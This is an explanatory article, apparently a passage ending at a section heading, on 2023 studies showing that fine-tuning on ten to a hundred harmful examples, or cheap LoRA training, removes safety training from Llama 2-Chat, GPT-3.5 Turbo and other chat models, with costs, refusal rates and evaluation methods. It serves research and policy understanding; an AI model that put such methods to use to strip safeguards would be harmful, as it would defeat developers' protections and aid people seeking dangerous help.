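# How cheap fine-tuning was shown to remove safety training from language models

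## What is safety training, and what does it mean to remove it by fine-tuning?

Large language models, which underlie chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers build them in stages. In pretraining, the longest stage, the model learns language and facts. Shorter stages then turn it into an assistant that follows instructions. Safety training is the part of these later stages that teaches the model to decline harmful requests, such as a request for help with fraud.

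In October 2023 several groups outside the large AI companies reported that a little further training could undo most of a language model's safety training. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, did this to a commercial OpenAI model with ten examples and for less than $0.20. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, spent less than $200 doing the same to the largest chat model that Meta had released for download. To interpret these figures, readers need to know what safety training does to a model and how the researchers decided that it had been removed.

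### From predicting text to declining requests

During pretraining, a model processes a vast amount of text, much of it from web pages. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that comes next. The result is a base model, which continues text. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that predicting the next token on a web page is a different aim from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

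Developers do not always remove harmful material before pretraining. In its report *Llama 2* (2023), Meta says it left toxic text in the pretraining data, partly so that the model would be useful for tasks such as detecting hate speech. A classifier rated about 0.2% of the documents as probably toxic. Meta warned that the base model needed significant safety tuning before deployment.

The next step is instruction tuning, in which people write example answers and the developer trains the base model to reproduce them. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for this work and used roughly 13,000 prompts to turn its base model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. Meta used 27,540 examples for Llama 2-Chat. Some of them paired a request the model should refuse with an answer that politely declined it.

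Both companies then used reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare two or more answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer, and the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. For a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, the training minimises

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score and $\sigma$ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The quantity is close to zero when the preferred answer scores far above the other, and large when the reward model has the two in the wrong order. Meta gathered more than 1.4 million comparisons of its own.

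In the last step the developer trains the chat model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. In slightly simplified notation, the objective in *Llama 2* is

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{p\sim D,\; g\sim \pi_\theta}\Big[R(g\mid p)-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(g\mid p)\,\|\,\pi_0(g\mid p)\big)\Big]$$

Here $p$ is a prompt from a collection $D$, and $g$ is an answer the model generates. The model in training is $\pi_\theta$, with weights $\theta$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts and answers. $R$ is the reward model's score. The second term is a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of $\pi_0$, the model as it stood when RLHF began. The divergence is zero if the probabilities are identical. The number $\beta$ sets how much the penalty counts. Meta used 0.01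 for its two smaller models and 0.005 for the two larger ones.

The penalty is needed because reward models are imperfect. A chat model trained hard to score well can drift into answers that the reward model rates highly but people dislike, and keeping the model close to its starting point limits that drift. It also means that RLHF looks for a good model close to the one it began with, which is relevant to why so little training reverses the result, as discussed later.

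Safety enters this objective through $R$. Meta trained two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, because the two aims conflict. For example, detailed instructions for making a bomb are helpful to the person who asked for them, but unsafe. For the safety model, annotators wrote prompts meant to draw out a bad answer, then picked the safer of two answers. The prompts covered crime, hateful or otherwise harmful conduct, and unqualified medical, legal or financial advice. During RLHF, Meta used the safety score as the reward if it had tagged the prompt as risky or if the answer's safety score was below 0.15. Otherwise, it used the helpfulness score.

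When a request is dangerous, the training rewards the response that raters thought safest. This is often a refusal, in which the model declines to do what the user asked, usually gives a reason, and sometimes offers a harmless alternative. In an example from Meta, an early version of Llama 2-Chat was asked for a scam email requesting 10,000 dollars and wrote a usable one about a robbery abroad. The final version declined and called the request unethical and potentially illegal.

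Developers can use RLHF to teach a model to comply with harmful requests as readily as to refuse them, so RLHF is not the same thing as safety training. When Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT, they had their labelers put helpfulness first, even when a user asked for something harmful. They told labelers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluation.

Safety training gives the model a somewhat blunt tendency to refuse. Meta tested Llama 2-Chat on 210 harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as a request for a "Christmas Crack" recipe, and the model wrongly refused more of them when it had been trained on more safety data. Words such as "bomb" could be enough to confuse it. It wrongly refused only about 0.05% of ordinary prompts. Safety training shifts probability from some answers to others. Nothing in its objective deletes what the model learned during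 pretraining, and further training can shift the probability back.

### Fine-tuning: the same operation with other targets

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. Companies use it to adapt a general model to their own tasks, and the developers encourage them to. Qi and colleagues write it as

$$\min_{\Delta\theta}\; \sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p\big(a_i \mid [s_i,u_i];\ \theta+\Delta\theta\big)$$

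There are $m$ examples. Each consists of a system prompt $s_i$ (standing instructions to the model), a user's message $u_i$ and a target answer $a_i$. The weights of the finished chat model are $\theta$, and $\Delta\theta$ is the change that the training makes to them. Since $p$ is the probability of the target answer, making the sum small means making the target answers likely. If the model gives a target a chance of one in a thousand, that example adds about 6.9 to the sum; at one in two it adds about 0.7. (Whole answers have far smaller probabilities than these, but the arithmetic is the same.)

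Instruction tuning uses essentially the same formula. When Meta trained its model on example refusals, it raised the probability of refusals. Harmful fine-tuning uses examples that comply with harmful requests, so it raises the probability of compliance. Benign fine-tuning uses ordinary data and isn't intended to weaken safety training. The formula lacks the penalty term used in RLHF, so nothing in it keeps the model close to its starting point. Removing safety training doesn't require locating it inside the model. "Removal" means only that the model answers harmful requests it used to decline, while keeping its other abilities.

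In full fine-tuning $\Delta\theta$ can touch every weight, which for a large model takes a great deal of computer memory. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is the economical alternative that Lermen and colleagues used. Most of a language model's weights sit in large tables of numbers, or matrices, and in the ordinary model a matrix $W$ turns an input $x$ into an output $Wx$. LoRA leaves $W$ fixed and adds a correction:

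$$h = Wx + BAx$$

Only $A$ and $B$ change during training. $B$ starts out filled with zeros, so that at first the model behaves exactly as before.

The two new matrices have far fewer entries than $W$ because of their shapes. Suppose $W$ has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, or about 67.1 million entries. For a correction of rank 8, $A$ has 8 rows and 8,192 columns, and $B$ has 8,192 rows and 8 columns. Together they have 131,072 entries, about 0.2% as many as $W$. The trained matrices also fit in a small file, which people can share and attach to their own copy of the model, like a software plugin.

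### Who controls the training

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, such as Llama 2-Chat, and change them. The user chooses the data, method and length of the training, runs it on a private or rented machine without anyone else needing to know, and keeps the result. Lermen and colleagues stress that releasing the weights is also irreversible, since a developer cannot recall a model after learning what people can turn it into.

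With a fine-tuning service, the customer uploads examples, the provider trains the model on its own machines, and the customer can then use the altered model but never sees its weights. When Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's service for GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023, the only training setting they could choose was the number of epochs (passes through the data). *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that by June 2025 a customer fine-tuning the later GPT-4o-mini could also choose the batch size (how many examples go into each update) and the random seed, though OpenAI did not specify the training method.

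A company that offers fine-tuning as a service can screen the training examples, test the new model before handing it over, and monitor how customers use it. A developer gives up these chances to intervene when it publishes a model's weights. However, a provider's safeguards can make experiments harder to interpret. Fraser and colleagues could not separate the effect of fine-tuning GPT-4o-mini from that of whatever safeguards OpenAI had added around it.

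### How researchers measure removal

Fine-tuning can remove safety training to varying degrees. Researchers usually measure how much it has removed by sending the model the same list of harmful requests before and after fine-tuning and comparing the answers.

The simplest measure is the refusal rate, the share of those requests that the model declines. Lermen and colleagues measured it with two lists. AdvBench, which other researchers had published earlier in 2023, has 520 harmful instructions. They found it limited, so they built RefusalBench, which has 783 questions in seven categories of misuse and another 103 on copyright. They had GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, write the questions from a smaller number of seed prompts. To detect refusals, a program searched the tested model's answers for stock phrases such as "I cannot fulfill your request".

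Phrase matching costs almost nothing, but it can count harmful answers as refusals and harmless answers as harmful. Qi and colleagues found an answer that gave instructions for smuggling but counted as a refusal because it contained the word "illegal". In another case, a model asked for a scientific-looking article linking vaccines to autism wrote one that reported no link, and the method classed it as harmful because it used none of the stock phrases. A human reader catches such cases, and Lermen and colleagues had someone read all 886 RefusalBench answers from their largest Llama model. Where the human and the program disagreed on the total, they reported the higher count of refusals, which made their fine-tuning look less effective.

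Qi and colleagues preferred to have GPT-4 judge the answers. They assembled 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that OpenAI's policy forbids and Meta's largely forbids too. Some came from other researchers' collections of test prompts, often reworded, and others were generated by language models. GPT-4 received the policy, the instruction, the model's answer and a scoring guide, and scored the answer's harmfulness from 1 (the model declined or steered the conversation elsewhere) to 5 (it did what the user wanted without reservation). The researchers reported the average score and the harmfulness rate, which is the share of answers that scored 5. The harmfulness rate is a stricter test than phrase matching, which counts an answer as harmful if it contains no stock refusal phrase. For one fine-tuned version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, phrase matching flagged 44.6% of the answers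 as harmful, while GPT-4 gave a 5 to 31.8%.

To check GPT-4's scoring, four of the paper's authors scored 400 answers using the same guide. Their agreement with GPT-4 on the full five-point scale was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.54 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give). When they reduced the scale to harmful or not harmful, kappa rose to 0.79. Neither figure directly measures agreement on the harmfulness rate, which counts only answers scored 5. An answer that contains forbidden material but does not quite do what the user asked gets a 4 and is not counted.

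The choice of questions also affects how safe a model appears. Qi and colleagues left out tailored legal advice, medical diagnosis and high-risk government decisions because OpenAI's models already complied with most such requests, despite the company's policy. This is reasonable in a study of what fine-tuning removes, but it makes the original model look safer than a test of the whole policy would. They also withheld the 330 instructions from general release, and RefusalBench is available only on request. These restrictions are easy to defend, but they make the figures harder for outsiders to check.

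Chance is another source of error. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned small open-weight models several times, changing only the random seed. In the most extreme case, the model fulfilled 73% of harmful requests with one seed and 82% with another. Most studies use a single run. A nine-point difference does little to weaken the 2023 findings, in which harmfulness rates rose from under 2% to 50% or more, but it is enough to make a comparison between two defences of similar strength unreliable.

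These measures don't show whether the model is still capable, so researchers also run general benchmarks before and after fine-tuning. Lermen and colleagues used MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects, and HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the sensible continuation of a passage. Qi and colleagues used MT-Bench, which rates answers to general requests from 1 to 10. A steady score shows that fine-tuning did not ruin the model, but it is only indirect evidence of how well the model performs dangerous tasks, since the benchmarks test ordinary ones.

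The largest gap in the evidence is that an answer that is not a refusal may still be useless. Fraser and colleagues show this with a request for insults to use on a relative. One fine-tuned model replied with a vague remark about the economy, and another produced a string of abuse. The automatic evaluator counted both as having fulfilled the request, although a separate tool that scores toxicity from 0 to 1 gave the first answer 0.04 and the second 0.90. Fraser and colleagues raise the same doubt about cyber-attack code that is incomplete or does not work, and they point to newer benchmarks that score a model's willingness and capability together. Qi and colleagues' scoring guide partly addresses this problem, since an answer must carry out the instruction to earn a 5. But GPT-4 assigns the score from the text alone, without running the malware or trying out the fraud, so a fluent, confident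 answer that would fail in practice can still earn a 5.

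## What was known before the first papers, and by whom?

Before October 2023, academics and at least one AI company had foreseen that fine-tuning would undo safety training. Hobbyists were already sharing chat models that seldom refused requests, though most of these models had never had any safety training. A claim to have been first could therefore mean foreseeing the problem, removing a model's safety training, or measuring the effect and publishing it.

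### Predictions

The clearest early warning came from Stanford University. In *Self-Destructing Models*, first posted in November 2022, Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues asked how a developer could release a model's weights without also equipping people who want to do harm. In the version published at a conference in August 2023, a table of existing safeguards lists as a weakness of safety training that it "can be bypassed by fine-tuning or prompt engineering" (prompt engineering means wording a request so that the model complies). That version covers events from 2023, including the leak of Meta's first LLaMA model, so August 2023 is the safest date for the remark.

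Henderson and colleagues also expected adaptation to take little computing power. They argued that American export controls on AI chips might slow the pretraining of new models but would do little to limit small-scale adaptation, because people could already adapt even the largest models on ordinary hardware. Restricting access to the weights had not worked either. Meta gave LLaMA only to people who applied for it, but someone soon put the files on a public file-sharing network.

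But their one example of using fine-tuning to get past a model's restrictions was weak. Someone had trained GPT-J, a freely available model, on posts from the forum 4chan and set it to post there. GPT-J was a base model that had never learned to refuse anything, so the example shows that fine-tuning can make a model more toxic, not that it can remove safety training.

As a remedy, they proposed a "self-destructing" model, which would remain easy to adapt to acceptable tasks but hard to adapt to a harmful one. They imagined an attacker who tries many ways of fine-tuning the model and keeps whichever works best. The defence succeeds if even the best of these needs so much data or computing that the attacker would do as well to train a new model from scratch. They used meta-learning, which takes into account how the model will respond to later training. They tried the method on a small model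 similar to BERT, an early language model used mainly for classifying text. It largely prevented the model from learning to identify people's gender and left its ability to classify their professions intact. A simpler method without meta-learning did not make the attacker's task much harder.

This experiment tested something very different from a chatbot that declines to help with fraud. Lermen and colleagues doubted that the method would carry over to a general model such as Llama 2, and noted that it needs a lot of computing. But Henderson and colleagues had identified the right threat, an attacker who holds the weights and can retrain them. Henderson later co-wrote the October 2023 paper by Qi and colleagues, which measured the problem.

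OpenAI had considered the risk by 22 August 2023, when it opened fine-tuning of GPT-3.5 Turbo to customers. It said in the announcement that it would screen customers' training data with two automated systems, one of them based on GPT-4, to "preserve the default model's safety features", which implies that it believed some data could damage those features. OpenAI had also seen fine-tuned versions of the model in a private trial before the launch. It reported that customers in the trial got better control of tone and format, but did not report whether the models still refused harmful requests.

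OpenAI may have tested harmful fine-tuning and found that it worked, or it may have added the screening it announced as an obvious precaution, without testing. Either way, the company foresaw the danger from unsafe training data about six weeks before the first papers. It did not mention the danger from ordinary data that Qi and colleagues later reported.

### How much data it takes to change a model

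Both OpenAI and Meta had also published work on changing a model's behaviour with small datasets. In *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets* (June 2021), OpenAI researchers described fine-tuning GPT-3 on a small set of texts chosen to reflect particular values. Much of the effort went into writing the texts. Under one set of guidelines, writers had to rework answers into an encyclopedic style, 100 to 400 words long, factually correct and free of personal feeling. *The Ghost in the Machine has an American accent* (2022), a study of the values in GPT-3's output, describes such datasets as a promising alternative to retraining a model, though costly because of the human labour involved.

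In May 2023, Meta's researchers taught a model called LIMA to follow instructions with only 1,000 examples, a small fraction of the number Meta used for Llama 2-Chat.

Anyone who knew these results could have guessed that a small dataset could also train a model towards harmful behaviour. But both teams had started from base models and trained them towards behaviour they wanted, so neither result showed how a model would respond to fine-tuning after a company had given it extensive safety training. A developer could reasonably have hoped that such training would take some effort to undo.

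Even the people who ran the experiments were unsure about the cost. Jeffrey Ladish, a co-author of the paper by Lermen and colleagues, recalled in an interview with Filan (2024), *AI Security with Jeffrey Ladish*, that most people expected cheap removal of safety training to be possible. He was fairly confident of it himself, but he did not know whether it would be expensive or very easy. It was easier than he had expected, and other groups then found it easier still. The price and the number of examples were therefore more surprising in October 2023 than the fact that removal worked.

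### Models that never learned to refuse

By the spring of 2023, hobbyists were publishing models they called "uncensored", which anyone could download and which answered many requests that ChatGPT would decline. Most were built from models that had never had safety training, so they were not earlier cases of the October result, in which fine-tuning removed it.

The best-known maker of uncensored models was Eric Hartford, an independent developer. In *Uncensored Models*, he explained why the freely available chat models of the time refused some requests. Groups outside the large companies trained a base model such as LLaMA on thousands of questions and answers, usually collected by putting the questions to ChatGPT. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to refuse some requests, so some of the answers were refusals. A model trained on them learned to refuse as well, though its makers may not have intended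 this.

Hartford took such a collection, deleted as many of the refusals as he could find, along with answers he considered biased, and trained a fresh copy of the base model on the rest. He adapted similar work that someone else had done for another model, Vicuna. The resulting model followed instructions and had seen few examples of refusing. He argued that a novelist may need to write about a villain doing evil things, that other countries and political groups may not share American values, and that a program on his own computer should do what he asks. He also argued that people who want to add their own safety training need to start from a model that has none.

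Hartford started with a base model that had no safety training to undo, and left out the safety training that the original makers had included. Lermen and colleagues instead took a model that had already been through safety training and reversed its effect.

Hartford's method needs the weights of a base model, so a company could block it by releasing only the finished chat model. It also doesn't work on a fine-tuning service that offers only a chat model. The October method works on the chat model itself, so withholding the base model does not protect against it. An uncensored LLaMA was evidence that people wanted such models and could make them cheaply, but not that safety training is fragile.

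Gade, Ladish and Lermen (2023), in *unRLHF*, compared the two kinds of model by measuring the share of about 750 harmful prompts, in seven categories, that each model answered helpfully. Meta's Llama 2-Chat answered almost none. The best uncensored model they could test, one of Hartford's built on Llama 2, answered about 64%. Their own version of Llama 2-Chat, fine-tuned to remove its refusals, answered about 90%. The models also differed in their training data, so the gap cannot be attributed to the starting point alone. But a user who only wanted a model that would answer most harmful questions could already get one before the October papers.

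Gade and colleagues began with a model of the second-hand kind. In the summer of 2023, on a fellowship programme for new AI safety researchers, they worked on Alpaca, a version of LLaMA that a Stanford team had trained to follow instructions and that refused some harmful ones. They tried to make it behave like a base model again. This cost about $50 for the smallest version, but the results were erratic and the altered model often repeated itself. It was an actual attempt to undo refusals before October, though Alpaca's refusals were few and weakly taught. When Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July, the group switched to its chat model, which had had far more safety training.

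### A demonstration at the Senate

On 13 September 2023, in a closed meeting with senators, Tristan Harris made the first widely reported claim that someone had removed Llama 2's safety training. Harris co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, which campaigns on the social effects of technology. Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, had convened technology executives, campaigners and researchers, and more than two-thirds of the Senate attended. According to the Press Herald, Harris said his team had removed Llama 2's safety controls with $800 and a few hours of work, and that the model then gave instructions for developing a biological weapon. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, replied that anyone could find such information on the internet. Meta declined to comment.

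It is unclear what Harris's team had done to the model. The verb "strip", the price and the hours all suggest that they had altered its weights, since prompting a downloaded model takes little time or money. Other press accounts of the exchange mention only that the model produced the instructions after some prompting, which is compatible with this because even an altered model needs a prompt. If the team did train a model, they could have started from Llama 2's base model, as Hartford did, in which case there was no safety training to remove. In the Center for Humane Technology's podcast episode *Inside the First AI Insight Forum in Washington* (2023), released five days later, Harris and his colleague Aza Raskin discuss what it was like to criticise Meta's model in front of Zuckerberg. The episode's published summary describes no method.

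Fine-tuning is therefore the most likely explanation, but outsiders cannot check it. Harris gave no refusal rate, no comparison with the original model and no account of the training. Nobody outside his team could judge whether the instructions were correct. His demonstration is evidence that people were removing safety training this way before October, but it is not a measurement of the effect.

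In the opening remarks that Meta prepared for the same meeting, *Mark Zuckerberg's Remarks at AI Forum*, Zuckerberg (2023) listed the safeguards around Llama 2, including the choice of training data, fine-tuning, attacks by internal and external testers, and extra filters that cloud companies would add to the versions "most people will actually use". He presented these safeguards as a reason to think open release responsible, but did not mention that someone who downloads the weights can leave out the filters and retrain the model.

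### What the laboratories could have known

Meta's technical documents have a similar gap. Lermen and colleagues point out that the *Llama 2* report covers safety training and red teaming, in which people attack a system to find its faults, in detail but doesn't discuss whether someone might fine-tune the model to remove its safeguards. For the British government's AI Safety Summit later that year, Meta (2023) described how its red teams had attacked the model, giving examples such as hypothetical questions, misspelt requests and long conversations. These all involve talking to the model, but they were only examples, so the teams may also have tried retraining it.

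Meta also said in that document that it had tested whether its models could help someone make nuclear, biological, chemical or cyber weapons, and that its findings "were marginal and were mitigated". If the mitigation was more safety training, fine-tuning could remove it. "Marginal" is more reassuring, provided the testers used a version of the model that did not refuse, since they could learn little about what a model knows about anthrax if it declined to discuss it.

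Meta certainly had versions of Llama 2 from before its safety training. As Gade and colleagues note, the *Llama 2* report includes answers from before and after the safety stage of RLHF. OpenAI had a comparable model in InstructGPT. Any company that builds a chat model in stages has a base model and probably several intermediate ones, and its staff can ask these models questions that the finished product would refuse. The laboratories could therefore see directly that safety training left the underlying abilities in place, while outsiders had to infer it from jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer what it would normally refuse.

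However, an intermediate model shows only what an attacker would gain by removing safety training. To learn how hard the removal is, someone has to try it on the finished model. Judging by what outsiders later spent, this would have taken a laboratory with the weights, data and staff a few days at most. Meta had a particular reason not to try. It published the Llama 2 base models alongside the chat models, which surprised Gade and colleagues, so anyone could already start from weights that had no safety training, however resistant the chat model was. If Meta skipped the test, that would explain why, but it does not explain why the company presented the chat model's safety as a safeguard for the whole release.

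### In what sense outsiders were first

Ladish said he thought that, as of the summer of 2023, "no one had tested" whether someone could cheaply reverse a chat model's safety training. He had earlier helped to build the information security team at Anthropic, a leading AI company, so his impression carries some weight, but he could hardly have known what every laboratory had tried. His career also blurs the line between insiders and outsiders, although by the time of the papers he was running Palisade Research, a small organisation that studies the dangerous abilities of AI systems, and Lermen listed himself as unaffiliated.

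Apart from imitations such as Alpaca, outside researchers had little safety training to remove until Meta released Llama 2-Chat in July 2023 and OpenAI opened GPT-3.5 Turbo to fine-tuning in August. Meta had released the original LLaMA only as a base model, and OpenAI's older fine-tuning service offered GPT-3 base models. Several groups had published results within three months of Llama 2-Chat's release. OpenAI had been training models with human feedback since at least early 2022 and could have run the same experiment at any time.

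Outsiders were therefore the first to publish measurements of how far, and how cheaply, fine-tuning removes a major developer's safety training. They were not the first to foresee the problem, since OpenAI was already screening training data against it. However, Henderson and colleagues, who were also outsiders, had described the threat in print before OpenAI did.

The public record cannot show whether a laboratory made the discovery privately. A company would have published nothing if it had never tried harmful fine-tuning, or if it had tried it and thought the result too obvious to report or too useful to attackers. Only dated records of internal tests could distinguish these cases. Outsiders added evidence that people without access to a laboratory could examine. When Harris described his demonstration to the Senate, Zuckerberg could dismiss it in a sentence. A month later, people had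 refusal rates, costs and comparisons with the original models to argue about.

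## What did the first experiments do and find?

Four papers from October 2023 contain the kind of measurements that Harris did not give the senators. Two university groups each published one in the first days of the month, and researchers connected with Palisade Research published the other two at the end. All four tested Llama 2-Chat, which Meta had released in sizes of 7, 13 and 70 billion weights. The three groups chose their training examples and test questions separately, so a result they all found is unlikely to be due to one group's methods.

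Llama 2-Chat was a difficult target because Meta had trained it for safety with example refusals, RLHF and a third technique, which *Llama 2* calls context distillation. Meta put an instruction to be safe and responsible before prompts, collected the model's safer answers, and trained the model to give them without the instruction.

### One hundred examples and eight models

*Shadow Alignment* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested the widest range of models, with eight chat models from five organisations, each with 7 or 13 billion weights. The researchers worked at Fudan University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the University of California, Santa Barbara. The Shanghai AI Laboratory had developed one of the eight models, InternLM, so the paper was not purely the work of outsiders.

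The researchers preferred chat models to base models because a chat model already follows instructions, which makes it more useful to someone with bad intentions. They fine-tuned each model on 100 harmful questions paired with answers that complied. To keep the cost down, they had existing language models write the questions and answers, then checked them by hand. Training took at most an hour on one GPU, the kind of processor developers use to train language models.

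The researchers then tested each model with 200 other questions about illegal activity, hate speech and malware. None of the training examples covered these three subjects, so a model that answered the questions had learned to comply more generally. A program sorted the answers first and people then checked the rest, because some models began with a refusal but went on to answer anyway. The violation rate is the share of questions that a model answered. The researchers also ran six ordinary benchmarks, on subjects such as general knowledge, mathematics and reading.

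| Model | Violation rate before | Violation rate after | Benchmark average before | Benchmark average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-Chat 7B (Meta) | 0.0% | 98.5% | 47.2 | 47.3 |
| Llama 2-Chat 13B (Meta) | 0.0% | 99.5% | 55.8 | 55.1 |
| Falcon 7B (Technology Innovation Institute) | 25.5% | 99.0% | 35.0 | 35.6 |
| InternLM 7B (Shanghai AI Laboratory) | 14.0% | 99.0% | 46.2 | 48.8 |
| Baichuan 2 7B (Baichuan) | 18.0% | 98.0% | 49.1 | 48.4 |
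| Baichuan 2 13B (Baichuan) | 19.0% | 99.5% | 57.1 | 57.5 |
| Vicuna 7B (Large Model Systems Organization) | 18.0% | 99.5% | 49.5 | 48.5 |
| Vicuna 13B (Large Model Systems Organization) | 8.0% | 98.5% | 55.1 | 55.0 |

After fine-tuning on 100 examples, all eight models answered between 98% and 99.5% of the test questions. Before fine-tuning, Falcon had answered a quarter of them and Llama 2-Chat none, so refusing more at the outset gave a model no visible protection. But because every score was close to the maximum, the test can't show whether fewer examples would have affected some models less than others. The researchers varied the number of examples only for the larger Llama model, which answered 93% of the questions after 50 examples and all of them after 500.

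The benchmark averages hardly changed, and the largest drop was one point. Seven of the eight models did slightly worse in mathematics, however, with the larger Llama model dropping from 43.1 to 40.6. Some other scores rose, and Yang and colleagues suggest that safety training had been limiting those abilities. Differences of a few points may also be due to chance.

The effect carried over to languages absent from the training examples. The researchers translated the 200 questions into Chinese and French with Google Translate and tried them on the two larger models from Meta and Baichuan. Before fine-tuning, Llama 2-Chat answered none of the questions in English, but 19.5% in Chinese and 19.0% in French. Afterwards it answered 98.5% in Chinese and 92.5% in French. The Baichuan model went from 7.0% to 88.0% in Chinese and from 17.5% to 97.0% in French. The compliance Llama 2-Chat learned from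 100 English examples therefore carried over to Chinese and French more completely than the refusals Meta had taught it.

The model's compliance also lasted through longer conversations, although every training example was a single question and answer. Two people continued 30 conversations that had begun with an unsafe answer, and in 28 of them the next answer was also unsafe. The rate fell slightly by the third and fourth turns. Because the model had already complied in all 30 conversations, this test measures whether compliance persists, not how often it occurs.

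### Ten examples and a commercial model

Qi and colleagues at Princeton, Virginia Tech, Stanford and IBM Research used even fewer examples. They fine-tuned the smallest Llama 2-Chat model directly and GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose weights they could not see, through OpenAI's service.

The simplest experiment fine-tuned models on 10, 50 or 100 openly harmful requests, each paired with an answer that complied. The researchers checked by hand that every example was harmful, and made sure that none appeared among the 330 test instructions. They gave the original and fine-tuned models the same standing instructions, so that any difference in their answers came from the training.

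| Model | Measure | Before | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Harmfulness rate | 1.8% | 88.8% | 87.0% | 91.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Average score (1 to 5) | 1.13 | 4.75 | 4.71 | 4.82 |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Harmfulness rate | 0.3% | 50.0% | 80.3% | 80.0% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Average score (1 to 5) | 1.06 | 3.58 | 4.52 | 4.54 |

Training the Llama model on ten examples took five gradient steps. In each step, the training program used a batch of examples to calculate how each weight should change to make the target answers more likely, then adjusted all the weights slightly. After the fifth step, the model complied fully with half of the test instructions.

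Fine-tuning on ten examples did nearly all the damage to GPT-3.5 Turbo, and using a hundred added only three percentage points. The Llama model needed more examples and levelled off at about 80%. These results don't show that OpenAI's safety training was weaker than Meta's, because the models differ and the researchers could not see how OpenAI's service carried out the fine-tuning. Ten examples may have changed the weights of one model far more than those of the other.

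The figures for the small Llama model are lower than the 98.5% violation rate that Yang and colleagues reported for the same model after 100 examples. The results are compatible because Yang and colleagues counted every real answer, whereas the harmfulness rate includes only answers that GPT-4 scored 5 out of 5. The instructions used to measure the harmfulness rate also covered 11 kinds of forbidden use, compared with three in Yang and colleagues' test.

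GPT-4 was thus scoring another OpenAI product, which is a reason for caution about small differences in the table. But a rise from 1.8% to 88.8% is too large for scoring errors to explain. Qi and colleagues also report that the fine-tuned models kept their ordinary abilities and did slightly better on some tasks. In other experiments, they found that harmless training data could weaken safety training too, though less severely.

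These researchers were outsiders, but they had some help from the companies whose models they tested. OpenAI granted them credits for its services, and a Meta employee commented on their categories of harm.

### From 13 to 70 billion weights

The two papers from the end of October had three authors in common. In *BadLlama*, Gade, Lermen and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the 13-billion-weight version of Llama 2-Chat. Gade was at Conjecture, an AI company, and IIIT Lucknow, a technical university in India, while his three co-authors were at Palisade Research. The group submitted the paper on 31 October, almost three weeks after their first post about the work, and revised it twice the following spring.

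They stress how much work had gone into the safety training they were removing. By their account, Meta had hired more than 350 people for the first stage alone. Human reviewers had checked answers to 2,000 hostile prompts and found significantly fewer violations from Llama 2-Chat than from ChatGPT and several open-weight rivals.

For this paper, three contractors read the models' answers to the 783 questions in RefusalBench, without knowing which model had written them, and judged whether each was a refusal. They disagreed in 3% of cases, which the researchers settled themselves. The original Llama 2-Chat refused almost every request. The fine-tuned model complied with 99.5% of requests in most categories and 90% of those for hate speech. Hartford's uncensored model complied with 60% to 80%.

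On AdvBench, where a program detected refusals by searching for stock phrases, the fine-tuned model refused 2.1% of the instructions on the first attempt and none with three attempts. The original model refused 99.0% on the first attempt and 98.7% with three. Allowing repeated attempts is realistic because someone who is refused can ask again.

The earlier experiments left out Llama 2-Chat 70B, which was the most capable open-weight model at its release and therefore the most worrying one to alter. Yang and colleagues had lacked the hardware for models of that size, and Qi and colleagues had used the smallest version, so it was still possible that only small models lose their safety training so easily. Lermen and colleagues addressed this doubt by fine-tuning all three sizes of Llama 2-Chat. They used LoRA and stored the weights at reduced precision, so that even the largest fitted on a single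 GPU.

The original 70B model refused 744 of the 783 questions in RefusalBench (95%), while the fine-tuned model refused 5 (0.6%). Its scores on the two general benchmarks rose slightly, from 0.62 to 0.63 on MMLU and from 0.82 to 0.83 on HellaSwag. The training examples did not cover copyright, but the fine-tuned model refused only about a dozen of the 103 extra questions on that subject. This fits Yang and colleagues' finding that compliance spreads to subjects outside the training data.

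In the first version of the paper, Lermen and colleagues reported 618 refusals by the original model and 4 by the fine-tuned one. The original model's count rose to 744 in the later version, perhaps because they used a wider list of refusal phrases, since they counted its refusals by phrase matching alone. The later figure agrees better with the finding by contractors in *BadLlama* that the 13B model refused almost everything. Fine-tuning clearly worked in both versions, but the difference of 126 refusals for the same unaltered model shows that such counts can be rough.

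Lermen and colleagues also compared fine-tuning with a jailbreak. A simple change to the prompt, without any training, lowered the original Llama 2-Chat models' refusal rates on AdvBench from nearly 100% to between 35% and 55%. Fine-tuning was more reliable, because the altered model complied with plainly worded requests almost every time. The researchers also tried five machine-generated jailbreaks in a small test they describe as preliminary. These often failed and sometimes confused the model about what the user wanted. Lermen and colleagues later gave a talk on the work at a 2024 workshop of ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

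### What it cost, then and a year later

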